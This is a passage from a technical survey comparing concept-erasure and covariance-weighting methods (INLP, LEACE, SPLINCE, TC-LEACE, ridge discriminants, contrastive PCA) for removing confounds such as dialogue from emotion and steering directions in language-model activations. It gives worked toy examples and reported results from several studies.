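Neutral projection chooses axes by their variance in neutral text, while concept erasure starts from a label. Someone labels each text for a property such as topic, length or the presence of dialogue, and the method deletes whatever lets a linear classifier predict that label from the activations. To clean a fear direction this way, we would have to name a suspected confound and label texts for it, but we would then know what the deletion targets.

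### Three erasure algorithms

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. For a label with two values, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. Call its weight vector $w$.
2. Delete the part of every activation that lies along $w$, replacing $a$ by $a - \frac{w^\top a}{w^\top w}\,w$. The classifier now gives every activation the same score.
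3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat, until no classifier beats always guessing the most common label.

The repetition is necessary because other directions usually predict the label too. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, using each word's gender association as the label. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. They also compared ten learned directions with ten chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". Deleting the learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for the hand-chosen ones. Removing a few obvious contrasts may therefore leave much of a confound in place.

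Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the rounds with a game between two players:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{P}\,\sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\ \theta^\top P a_n\big)$$

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" treats erasure as a game between two players. One chooses a predictor $\theta$ to make the loss $\ell$ on the labels $z_n$ small, and the other chooses an orthogonal projection $P$, which deletes a fixed number of dimensions, to make that loss large. The paper gives no exact solution for classification, because the set of projections isn't convex. Its method, R-LACE, instead searches a larger convex set, alternating gradient steps between the two players.

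For linear regression there is an exact solution, which is to delete the direction of the covariance between the activations and the label. INLP instead starts by deleting the direction of the regression weights. These directions usually differ, so INLP may delete more dimensions than it needs to. With a two-valued label, the covariance points along $m$, the difference between the mean activations with and without the property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares deleting $m$ alone with 35 rounds of INLP. Deleting $m$ alone hid the label about as well and changed words' nearest neighbours less.

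*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), named after its method, least-squares concept erasure, explains why one deletion is enough. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. For any convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if we replaced every activation with its class mean. If all the means are equal, these replacements are identical, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

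Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

$$r(a) = a - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{az}} W (a - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, $\Sigma_{az}$ is the covariance between activations and label, and $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The matrix $P_{W\Sigma_{az}}$ projects onto the whitened covariance with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. For a two-valued label, the formula simplifies to

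$$r(a) = a - \frac{m^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}{m^\top \Sigma^{-1} m}\; m$$

The fraction estimates how much of the confound an activation contains, and LEACE subtracts that many copies of $m$. In this form it is easy to compare with the other methods, assuming INLP uses a least-squares classifier:

| Method | Measures the confound along | Subtracts a multiple of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INLP, one round | $\Sigma^{-1}m$ | $\Sigma^{-1}m$ |
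| Orthogonal deletion of the mean difference | $m$ | $m$ |
| LEACE | $\Sigma^{-1}m$ | $m$ |

INLP needs more rounds because subtracting along $\Sigma^{-1}m$ usually leaves some difference between the means.

### An example where dialogue and fear go together

Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 if the passage contains dialogue and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the passage is frightening and −1 if it is calm. Half the passages are frightening. Dialogue occurs in 90% of the frightening passages and 10% of the calm ones.

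We want to erase dialogue. Activations average (1, 0.8) for passages with dialogue and (−1, −0.8) for those without, so the difference $m$ is (2, 1.6). It contains fear as well as dialogue because the two are correlated. Orthogonal deletion removes the part of each activation along $m$. LEACE accounts for the correlation and measures dialogue using only the first number. It then subtracts (1, 0.8) from the activations of passages with dialogue and adds it to the others.

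| Passage | Share | Original | Orthogonal deletion | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frightening, dialogue | 45% | (1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.12) | (0, 0.2) |
| Frightening, no dialogue | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−0.88, 1.10) | (0, 1.8) |
| Calm, dialogue | 5% | (1, −1) | (0.88, −1.10) | (0, −1.8) |
| Calm, no dialogue | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0.10, −0.12) | (0, −0.2) |

LEACE and orthogonal deletion both give passages with and without dialogue the same average. LEACE changes the activations less, with an average squared change of 1.64 compared with 1.78. It also leaves all the remaining variation on the fear axis, whereas orthogonal deletion leaves frightening passages with a negative dialogue number.

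But both methods also weaken the fear signal. After LEACE, a frightening passage with dialogue and a calm one without it differ by only 0.4 in the second number, down from 2. Such pairs make up 81% of all pairings of a frightening passage with a calm one. Deleting the first number would have removed dialogue and left fear intact, and neutral projection would do the same if dialogue varied in the neutral text and fear didn't.

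### From activations to directions

An eraser is a rule for changing activations, but we want to clean a direction $v$. If $P$ is the matrix part of the eraser, then apart from a constant, the score of an erased activation is

$$(Pa)\cdot v = a \cdot (P^\top v)$$

The direction to use for scoring is therefore $P^\top v$. For neutral projection, $P^\top = P$, so this is $Pv$. For LEACE, $P^\top v$ and $Pv$ usually differ. In the example, the raw fear direction $v$ is the difference between the frightening and calm averages, (1.6, 2). With LEACE, $P^\top v$ is (-1.6, 2), while $Pv$ is (0, 0.72).

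The guarantee of least change carries over to scores. Of all directions $u$ that give texts with and without the confound the same average score, $P^\top v$ minimises

$$(u-v)^\top \Sigma\,(u-v)$$

which is the average squared change in the centred scores. It isn't the closest such direction to $v$ in ordinary distance. In the example, $P^\top v$ is 3.2 away from $v$, while orthogonal deletion moves $v$ by only 2.5. (In two dimensions, both results point along the same axis and rank passages identically. With more dimensions they can rank them differently.)

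Neither half of LEACE's guarantee applies to a steering vector. LEACE keeps the average change small over the activations on which we fit it, but a steering vector is a single vector that may be very different from them. The protection against classifiers depends on the covariance between activations and label, which steering doesn't change, whatever the vector contains, because it adds the same vector to every activation.

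LEACE can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. For example, it maps (−1, 1), with a length of 1.41, to (0, 1.8). *LEACE* reports that, because of this, erasing parts of speech from the activations at every layer of a language model made the activations in some models grow until the computation failed. The paper fixes this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal eraser whenever the total variance would otherwise increase.

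The two kinds of deletion would not differ if activations varied equally in all directions. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, proves that deleting a concept direction from activations is the same as LEACE when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance. Language model activations are often far from this, since a single component can account for most of the variance.

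### How many dimensions each method deletes

LEACE deletes at most as many dimensions as the label has independent values. It deletes one dimension for a two-valued label or a single number such as text length. It deletes up to 99 for a list of 100 topics, because a text that has none of the first 99 topics must have the last one.

INLP can delete far more dimensions than LEACE. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and when the label to erase was one of 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of them without fully erasing it, while LEACE removed 17. The choice of method also changed where the information appeared to be. Erasing parts of speech harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 11 with LEACE, but at layer 6 with INLP. INLP's effect is hard to attribute to parts of speech because it removed hundreds of dimensions.

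Neutral projection can fall anywhere in this range. It deleted one axis in the two Qwen models and could delete up to 250 in Hollowell's replication. An eraser for 100 topics could therefore delete more dimensions than neutral projection does.

The number of dimensions is only a rough guide to the damage, as the language model experiment in *LEACE* shows. The researchers compared LEACE with an orthogonal eraser, SAL, which deletes the same subspace. They measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

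| Deleted at every layer | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random dimensions, same number | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech, LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech, SAL | 3.24 | 4.69 |

The orthogonal eraser made LLaMA worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone, which would give 2.90. SAL also skips LEACE's correction for the mean, which may explain part of the difference. Neutral projection is orthogonal too, but in its usual role it should do much less harm because it changes only the concept direction, not the model's activations.

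### Erasing the wanted concept

INLP does worse on the toy example. Its first round can delete the first number, which is ideal. But fear still predicts dialogue with 90% accuracy, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes the fear number and leaves nothing.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that this kind of failure can begin in the first round. Suppose a classifier maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. If one set of features predicts the confound perfectly, and the wanted features also separate the examples nearest the boundary, the classifier can widen its margin by giving the wanted features some weight, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy. Projecting out its weights then mixes the wanted features with the confound or deletes part of them.

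One test of INLP used classifiers that had been deliberately trained not to use the confound. Removing only the confound should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained a number word, and the confound was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, and did so sooner when the number-word and length labels agreed more often. Results were similar on three real datasets, where accuracy fell less when the two labels were unrelated.

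Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. When the labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing the sentence length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length. Accuracy dropped even though the classifiers didn't use the erased property. Kumar and colleagues point out that researchers often read such a drop as evidence that the model did use it.

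LEACE doesn't train a classifier, so the argument about margins doesn't apply to it directly. It still uses the correlation between labels and activations, which is why it shrank the fear differences in the example.

Joint subspace estimation, the method for which Holstege and colleagues assumed perpendicular subspaces, tries to protect the wanted concept by estimating it alongside the confound:

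1. Train two classifiers together, one for the concept and one for the confound, with their weight vectors at right angles.
2. Project out the concept's weights and train both again, until a statistical test finds no concept information left.
3. Keep the confound's latest weight vector, delete it from the original activations, and start again to look for another.

Cleaning then removes only the confound directions. In the example, fear and dialogue have perpendicular axes, so the method should delete just the first number. A linear classifier could still predict dialogue from fear, so the method loses the guarantee against such classifiers, but this is the right result for cleaning a fear direction. The assumption that the axes are perpendicular is much less likely to hold for a confound such as danger.

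Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep the guarantee and add a second condition. Their method appears in later work such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) under the name SPLINCE. With $z$ for the confound and $y$ for the wanted concept, it looks for the smallest change that satisfies

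$$P\,\Sigma_{az} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{ay} = \Sigma_{ay}$$

The extra condition keeps the covariance between the activations and the wanted concept. It can be met only if the two covariances point in different directions.

To test SPLINCE, they gave Llama models prompts about professions and measured what makes "he" more likely than "she" as the next word. Some professions suggest a gender only by stereotype, such as plumber, while others state it, such as waitress. The table shows how much the odds of "he" are multiplied when each property rises by one unit:

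| Model and eraser | Stereotype | Stated gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| with LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| with SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| with LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| with SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both erasers removed most of the effect of stereotypes, but SPLINCE kept more of the effect of stated gender. In Llama 2, SPLINCE made the effect of stated gender much stronger than in the original model. The erasure took place at the last layer. The same researchers report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, a serious limitation for emotion directions, which researchers often take from well before the last layer.

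SPLINCE also doesn't recover any information that LEACE loses. Holstege and colleagues proved that if two erasers delete the same subspace, a linear classifier trained afterwards without regularisation makes identical predictions with either. This holds in the example because orthogonal deletion, LEACE and SPLINCE all leave only a multiple of $f - 0.8z$, where $z$ and $f$ are the dialogue and fear numbers. Each method places that multiple along a different axis, which matters for components that can't adapt, such as the later layers of a finished model. SPLINCE has to stretch the activations to restore the covariance with fear, and its average squared change in the example is 4.56, almost three times that of LEACE.

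SPLINCE also poses a problem for steering, because it preserves the covariance between the activations and the wanted concept, and a difference-of-means direction points along that covariance. If we fit SPLINCE to the texts that gave us the fear direction, with fear as the wanted concept, it returns the steering vector unchanged, with the dialogue component still in it.

### Why an eraser must choose

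The trade-off between removing the confound and keeping the concept goes beyond any one algorithm. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, split the covariance with the confound label into parts:

$$\Sigma_{az} = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

In the example, $q$ is the share of passages that are frightening. Within the calm and the frightening passages, respectively, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the covariances with dialogue, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the shares of passages that contain dialogue, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the mean activations.

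An eraser makes the left side zero. If dialogue is more common in frightening passages than in calm ones, and the two groups' mean activations still differ after erasure, the last term isn't zero. At least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ must then be nonzero to cancel it, so dialogue remains readable within at least one group. The eraser can avoid this only by removing the average difference between frightening and calm passages. In the example, LEACE leaves dialogue readable among calm passages, which end up at −1.8 with dialogue and −0.2 without it.

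Researchers often check erasure by training a linear classifier on all the erased activations to see whether it can still detect the confound. LEACE guarantees that such a classifier fails on the data used to fit LEACE, so this check would miss a confound that remains among texts with the concept or among texts without it. Testing for the confound separately in each group is more informative.

He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes only the covariance within each group. For two-valued labels, it deletes at most two dimensions. In the example, it maps every frightening passage to (0.8, 1) and every calm one to (−0.8, −1), so it fully preserves the fear information, and dialogue has no separate effect.

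A test of TC-LEACE used 19,237 chest X-rays. The goal was to keep information about whether a lung had collapsed while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and a linear classifier for the diagnosis was less accurate. TC-LEACE recovered most of that lost accuracy, while the tube remained about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as after LEACE. The embeddings came from image models, so we don't know how large the benefit would be for concept directions in language models.

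Ravfogel and colleagues had already worked within groups in their fairness experiments, where they trained each round's classifier only on examples from one randomly chosen class of the main task. Similarly, for emotion directions, we could compare stories with more and less dialogue within each emotion, then project the average difference out of the fear direction.

Another remedy is to fit the eraser on texts where the confound and the concept are unrelated. If dialogue were equally common in frightening and calm passages, $m$ would be (2, 0), and orthogonal deletion and LEACE would both delete only the first number. INLP would do the same and then stop. A neutral corpus could supply such texts. We could label its dialogues for length, topic or the presence of code and fit an eraser to them, provided these properties affect activations similarly in the emotional stories. This would keep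 the labels used in concept erasure while taking the axes from texts outside the emotional corpus, which is the main advantage of neutral projection.

### Nonlinear traces and unnamed confounds

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. After INLP, a small neural network could still recover gender from the word embeddings with 85% accuracy. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found that kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, exceeded 99% accuracy after linear erasure. They also developed a nonlinear eraser, but it hid gender only from classifiers that used the same kind of kernel it was fitted with.

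This is a serious objection if the aim is to hide a property. It matters less for scores, because a score is a linear function of the activation. If the classes have equal means, no direction can give them different average scores. This argument doesn't cover steering, because the layers after the intervention aren't linear. *Shielded Representations* (2023) offers a nonlinear method that uses the gradients of a neural network classifier, but it calculates a separate projection for every activation, so it doesn't give us a single projection to apply to a concept direction.

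An unnamed confound is a bigger problem for cleaning, because an eraser targets only the concepts it is given. Sofroniew and colleagues named no confounds, so readers who wanted to replace neutral projection with an eraser would have to guess what to erase. A researcher could combine the two methods, using an eraser for suspected confounds that vary little in the neutral text, such as gestures in stories, and neutral projection for variation that nobody thought to label.

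None of these studies compares an eraser with neutral projection on the same concept directions. The closest practical case is the risk-taking experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, in which the instruction vectors lost most of their effect on the games once the researchers projected out named shortcuts. The researchers also removed directions taken from the study's other methods, such as removing the directions that affected the questionnaires from a vector that affected the games. The vectors then kept 92% to 102% of their effect, so the large loss came from removing the particular shortcuts rather than from deleting learned directions in general. The researchers did not try cleaning the same vectors with neutral text.

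To compare the methods directly, researchers could start with one set of raw emotion directions and one neutral corpus labelled for topic, length and format. They could clean the directions with neutral projection, with LEACE fitted to those labels, and with both, then test each version on texts where the labelled properties are unrelated to emotion. They would need many texts because, as He and colleagues show, the confound LEACE leaves in new data grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of texts used to fit it. For Gemma 2 27B and 500 dialogues, that ratio is about 9, so even a perfect result on the fitted dialogues would be weak evidence about new ones.

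## What if high-variance directions are weighted down instead of deleted?

Neutral projection either removes a neutral component entirely or leaves it unchanged. In the earlier spectrum, where variance falls as $1/i$, a 50% threshold deletes the 24th component and keeps the 25th, although their variances differ by only 4%. Other methods avoid this jump by shrinking each component according to its variance.

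### Weights on the neutral components

With the neutral components again as coordinates, the raw direction has length $d_i$ along component $i$, and activations have variance $L_i$ along it. Each method multiplies $d_i$ by a weight $w_i$. Linear discriminant analysis divides each $d_i$ by $L_i$, and a ridge version first adds a constant $\lambda$ to $L_i$. Whitening, which LEACE also uses, divides activations by their standard deviation along each component. The table gives the separation $d'$ for the two earlier examples, in which neutral projection deletes only the first component.

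| Method | Weight $w_i$ | $d=(1,1)$, $L=(100,1)$ | $d=(3,1)$, $L=(4,1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw direction | 1 | 0.20 | 1.64 |
| Neutral projection | 0 for the top $k$, 1 for the rest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whitening the activations only | $1/\sqrt{L_i}$ | 0.78 | 1.74 |
| Ridge with $\lambda = 1$ | $1/(L_i + \lambda)$ | 1.000 | 1.769 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | $1/L_i$ | 1.005 | 1.803 |

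(Whitening both the activations and the direction divides by $\sqrt{L_i}$ twice, which gives the discriminant score.)

No other choice of weights can beat the discriminant, as long as both classes share the variances $L_i$ and the components are uncorrelated within each class. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$d'(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 L_i d_i^2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{d_i^2}{L_i}}$$

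and the two sides are equal when $w_i$ is proportional to $1/L_i$. Each component therefore adds $d_i^2/L_i$ to the square of the best possible separation. In the example with fear and topics, the topic component adds only 0.01 to the 1 from the other component, so deleting it costs almost nothing. In the other example, the first component adds 2.25 to 1, and deletion wastes most of the available signal.

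*Steering Awareness* (2025) uses the same expression, in the form $\alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$, for how easily a detector can tell that someone has added $\alpha v$ to a model's activations. Additions along low-variance directions are the easiest to detect because they take activations furthest outside their usual range.

The ridge version is a soft form of neutral projection. Multiplying all its weights by $\lambda$ changes only the length of the direction and gives

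$$w_i = \frac{\lambda}{L_i + \lambda}$$

This weight is close to 0 when the variance is much larger than $\lambda$, one half when they are equal, and close to 1 when the variance is much smaller. If $\lambda$ is the average variance per dimension, the 24th and 25th components of the $1/i$ spectrum get weights of 0.15 and 0.16.

When one component dominates, this ridge and neutral projection do almost the same thing. In the smaller Qwen2.5 model studied in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, the top component accounted for 99.74% of the neutral variance across 896 dimensions. With $\lambda$ set to the average variance, the ridge would shrink that component to about a thousandth of its length, while the others would keep 99.7% of theirs on average. Either method would probably have produced the large gains from cleaning in that study.

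### Weighting and bias

Weighting is less useful when the raw direction contains bias. Suppose again that the 3 in $d = (3,1)$ comes entirely from extra dialogue in the frightened training stories. Dividing by the variance reduces a confound but never removes it, so the discriminant direction, (0.75, 1), still contains a lot of dialogue. On texts where dialogue is unrelated to fear, this direction has a separation of 0.55, compared with 0.16 for the raw direction and 1.00 after deletion.

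The result also depends on which texts supply the variances. Discriminant analysis normally uses the variation within each class of the concept texts. If nearly every frightened story contains dialogue and nearly every calm one lacks it, dialogue varies little within either class, and the method gives it a large weight. For example, using a within-class variance of 0.25 for dialogue instead of 4 changes the direction to (12, 1) and lowers its separation on balanced texts to 0.04, which is worse than the raw direction's.

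Variances from a neutral corpus avoid this, for the same reason that neutral projection does: dialogue can vary there independently of fear. A researcher could therefore keep the neutral corpus of Sofroniew and colleagues and replace only the deletion step, using

$$v_\lambda = \lambda\,(\Sigma_{\text{neutral}} + \lambda I)^{-1} v$$

The formula needs no labels beyond those that produced $v$, and it replaces the variance threshold with a choice of $\lambda$.

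### Estimating thousands of variances

Neutral projection needs good estimates of only the top few components, but the discriminant needs good estimates of all of them, including the smallest. With fewer texts than dimensions, some of the estimated variances are zero and we can't divide by them. Adding $\lambda$ to each variance makes the division possible, but the result depends heavily on the size of $\lambda$.

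Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, work out what happens as $\lambda$ shrinks. Let the columns of $V$ be the axes along which the sample varies, with variances $e_i$. Then

$$\lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v = V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{e_i + \lambda}\right)V^\top v + (I - VV^\top)\,v$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the first term vanishes and only the part of $v$ outside the sample's variation remains. This is neutral projection with a threshold of 100%. With Hollowell's 500 dialogues and 4,608 dimensions, it would delete up to 499 axes. The other 4,109 would be untouched only because the dialogues didn't vary along them. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches the raw direction.

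Having more texts than dimensions doesn't entirely solve the problem. The Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the largest variance that pure noise should show, also gives the smallest:

$$\lambda_- = \sigma^2\left(1 - \sqrt{d/N}\right)^2$$

If noise has equal variance in every direction and there are twice as many independent texts as dimensions, the smallest estimated variance is 9% of the true value. Dividing by that estimate makes the direction's weight about 12 times too large. For the smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 12,810 comments and 896 dimensions, the weight would be up to 1.8 times too large.

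Even perfectly known variances leave the sampling error in $d_i$. If each class has $n$ texts, this error has variance $2L_i/n$. Dividing by $L_i$ turns it into score noise with a variance of $2/n$ for every component, large or small. Over $p$ components the noise adds up, and the separation is roughly

$$d' \approx \frac{D^2}{\sqrt{D^2 + 2p/n}}$$

where $D$ is the best possible separation. With 4,608 components and 1,200 texts per class, a direction that could have reached 1.80 reaches only about 0.98. A ridge reduces this loss by limiting how much the small components count relative to the large ones.

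Low-variance components are worth weighting up because they can carry information, but it's hard to tell real effects from accidents of the sample. Korun (*Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, 2026) compared groups of prompts designed to trigger different kinds of false statements in GPT-2 small. With 15 prompts per group, one measure on whitened activations separated two of the groups in 13 of 20 runs after correction for multiple tests. With 30 prompts per group, it separated them in only one run. Korun traced the false separation to the top 16 components, which held 98% of the variance.

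Some of the strongest effects in the same study were in the lowest third of the components, which together held less than 0.1% of the variance. These effects appeared in 16 of 20 runs after correction. However, that analysis used only the original 15 prompts per group, so they could also disappear with more prompts. Repeating a run with a new random seed changes the generated text but not the prompts, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the effects would hold for other prompts.

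### The best detector is usually not the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker tested how detection and steering change with $\lambda$, using 13 values from a thousandth to a thousand times the average variance, along with the plain difference of means. They ran the tests on versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 with 8 to 12 billion parameters, for two concepts: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. They estimated the covariance from variation within each concept's two classes, not from neutral text.

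They compared steering directions at an equal side effect instead of an equal length. For each direction, they calculated the strength that would change the model's next-word predictions on 200 Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount. They then measured how far steering at that strength moved the model towards true answers or positive words.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best with $\lambda$ near the average variance, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times the average, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. Across ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best detection direction was in 59 of 60 cases.

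These values of $\lambda$ correspond to very different amounts of cleaning. The Llama model has 4,096 dimensions, so a component with average variance explains 0.024% of the total. Detection was best when the ridge halved components of that size and shrank larger ones further. With $\lambda$ at 100 times the average, the ridge halves components that explain 2.4% and hardly changes the small ones. The best steering directions therefore resembled the result of a mild neutral projection, while the best detectors resembled that of a much more aggressive one.

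For truthfulness, the direction cleaned for detection, with $\lambda$ at the average variance, had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker explain this with a distinction from brain imaging between a filter, which is good for reading a signal, and a pattern, which is how the signal changes the measurements. The discriminant direction $w$ is the filter. Multiplying it by $\Sigma$, the covariance of all the activations, gives a vector along the difference of means, which is the pattern. Adding the filter to an activation therefore doesn't reproduce the change that accompanies the concept.

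They also predicted the steering results by assuming that only a push's component along the difference of means affects the output. Directions at the detection end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. With the side effect held fixed, pushes along these directions could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but that wasn't enough to compensate. The prediction correctly located the best steering directions in all six cases, though it underestimated some effects.

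Weighting first seemed to improve steering for sentiment. An intermediate $\lambda$ chosen on half of the test data had a 27% to 56% larger effect on the other half than the difference of means did. But the directions came from full-length openings of reviews, while the steering prompts used shorter openings with an added phrase. When the researchers computed the directions from the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. Weighting may therefore have helped mainly by removing differences between the two kinds of text. It could help emotion directions in the same way, since they usually come from stories but are used to steer conversations. Nobody has tested this with a ridge on neutral text.

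Comparing directions at an equal side effect instead of equal length also affects how we judge cleaning. If cleaning deletes a component that has no effect on the output, steering gets stronger at equal length because the rest of the direction is scaled up to make up the lost length. Steering doesn't get stronger at an equal side effect, because the deleted component added nothing to the side effect. Some of the steering gains from cleaning in other studies could therefore shrink if they were measured at an equal side effect.

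Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, got better results with a discriminant than with the difference of means. They steered small models towards correct reasoning in mathematics, using the outputs of attention heads, which have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. In Qwen3 1.7B, switching to the difference of means lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 1.4 to 5 percentage points. The largest drop was a difference of two answers on a test of 40 questions.

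The discriminant's advantage could come entirely from better detection, so this isn't clear evidence that it is a better direction to add. Wang and colleagues' method also uses the score along the direction to decide how hard to push at each step. With the difference of means, steps in correct reasoning were pushed 39% as hard as steps in incorrect reasoning, and the discriminant reduced these unnecessary pushes. One could test this explanation by setting the strength with the discriminant but adding the difference of means.

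In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) found that the difference of means generally steered better than the discriminant. They suggest that estimating the covariance reliably needs many more samples. They used 256 texts and a very small ridge constant, so their discriminant may have been close to the limit that deletes every axis in the sample.

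Better separation went with more reliable steering in Braun's experiments, but those compared different behaviours using one kind of direction. When Sadeghi and Becker varied the direction for a fixed concept, the direction that separated examples best was not the one that steered best. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), two directions that separated fake from real examples almost perfectly had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. Their cosines with the direction for changing the output were 0.12 and −0.06, so there can be many directions that detect a concept well but are little help in finding how to steer it.

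### Contrastive principal components

All the methods so far treat variation in the neutral or within-class texts as noise. Contrastive principal component analysis, which Abid and colleagues introduced in 2018, also measures how much the target texts vary. It looks for axes with high variance in the target data and low variance in a background set:

$$\max_{\|u\|=1}\; u^\top\left(\Sigma_{\text{target}} - \alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{background}}\right)u$$

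The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly background variation counts against an axis, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary principal components.

Suppose stories with different amounts of fear have variances of 100 along a topic axis and 5 along a fear axis, while neutral texts have variances of 100 and 1. Ordinary analysis of the stories ranks topic first. Subtracting the neutral variances with $\alpha = 1$ leaves 0 for topic and 4 for fear, so fear ranks first. The ranking depends heavily on $\alpha$, because topic still comes first for any value below about 0.96.

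*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses this idea to clean a steering direction. The method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, starts from several classes of text, one for each concept plus a class without any of them. For each class $c$, let $\delta_c$ be the displacement of its mean from the average of all the class means, and $\Sigma_c$ the covariance within the class. The scatter of the class is

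$$S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top$$

which includes both the variation within the class and its distance from the others. For a target class $t$ and the set $N_t$ of all other classes, called nuisance classes, the method forms

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N_t|}\sum_{c \in N_t} S_c$$

It takes the top $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ as the columns of a matrix $W_t$ and projects the target's displacement onto them:

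$$v_t = W_t W_t^\top \delta_t$$

The weights are 0 or 1, as in neutral projection, but this method keeps only 1 to 32 axes and deletes the rest. The constant $r$ controls how heavily the method penalizes an axis for variation in the other classes.

The earlier example with $d = (3,1)$ and $L = (4,1)$ shows what $r$ does. Assume that all the classes have these variances, that frightened stories are displaced by (3, 1), and that the other classes lie at the overall average. With $k = 1$ and the first number entirely bias, the results are:

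| $r$ | Direction, up to length | $d'$ on the same kind of stories | $d'$ on balanced texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| 3 | (1.39, 1) | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| 10 | (0.15, 1) | 1.40 | 0.96 |

At $r = 1$, the shared variances cancel, leaving the raw direction. Increasing $r$ gradually removes dialogue, but only the balanced texts show that 10 is the best of these values.

### The planted topic

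In the earlier test with a deliberately skewed training set, the plain mean-centred direction scored 0.306. Using labels to delete the planted topic axis raised this to 0.583. Without topic labels, the contrastive method reached 0.543, or 88% of its score with balanced texts. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the topic axis, with a cosine of 0.071.

The contrastive method thus achieved about 86% of the improvement from deleting the labelled axis. Not all of this gain came from removing the planted topic, because the method also did somewhat better with balanced texts (about 0.62 against 0.565). But the skew lowered its score by only about 0.07 points, compared with 0.26 for the plain direction, so the method clearly gave some protection.

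Like neutral projection, this method protects against a confound only if the confound varies in the comparison texts, as topics usually do. If only nervous characters wipe their palms, the gesture adds to the scatter of the nervous class and of almost no other class. The method will then tend to keep the gesture, even with a large $r$.

### Results across models and domains

The main experiment tests three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) on AxBench concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthful answers, for a total of 12 settings. For emotions, the models wrote short pieces on everyday tasks such as grocery shopping, and another model rated how strongly each piece expressed the target emotion. Contrastive Covariance Steering beat all six steering baselines in every setting. Its lead over the strongest baseline was 48% to 70% on AxBench and 13% to 27% on emotions.

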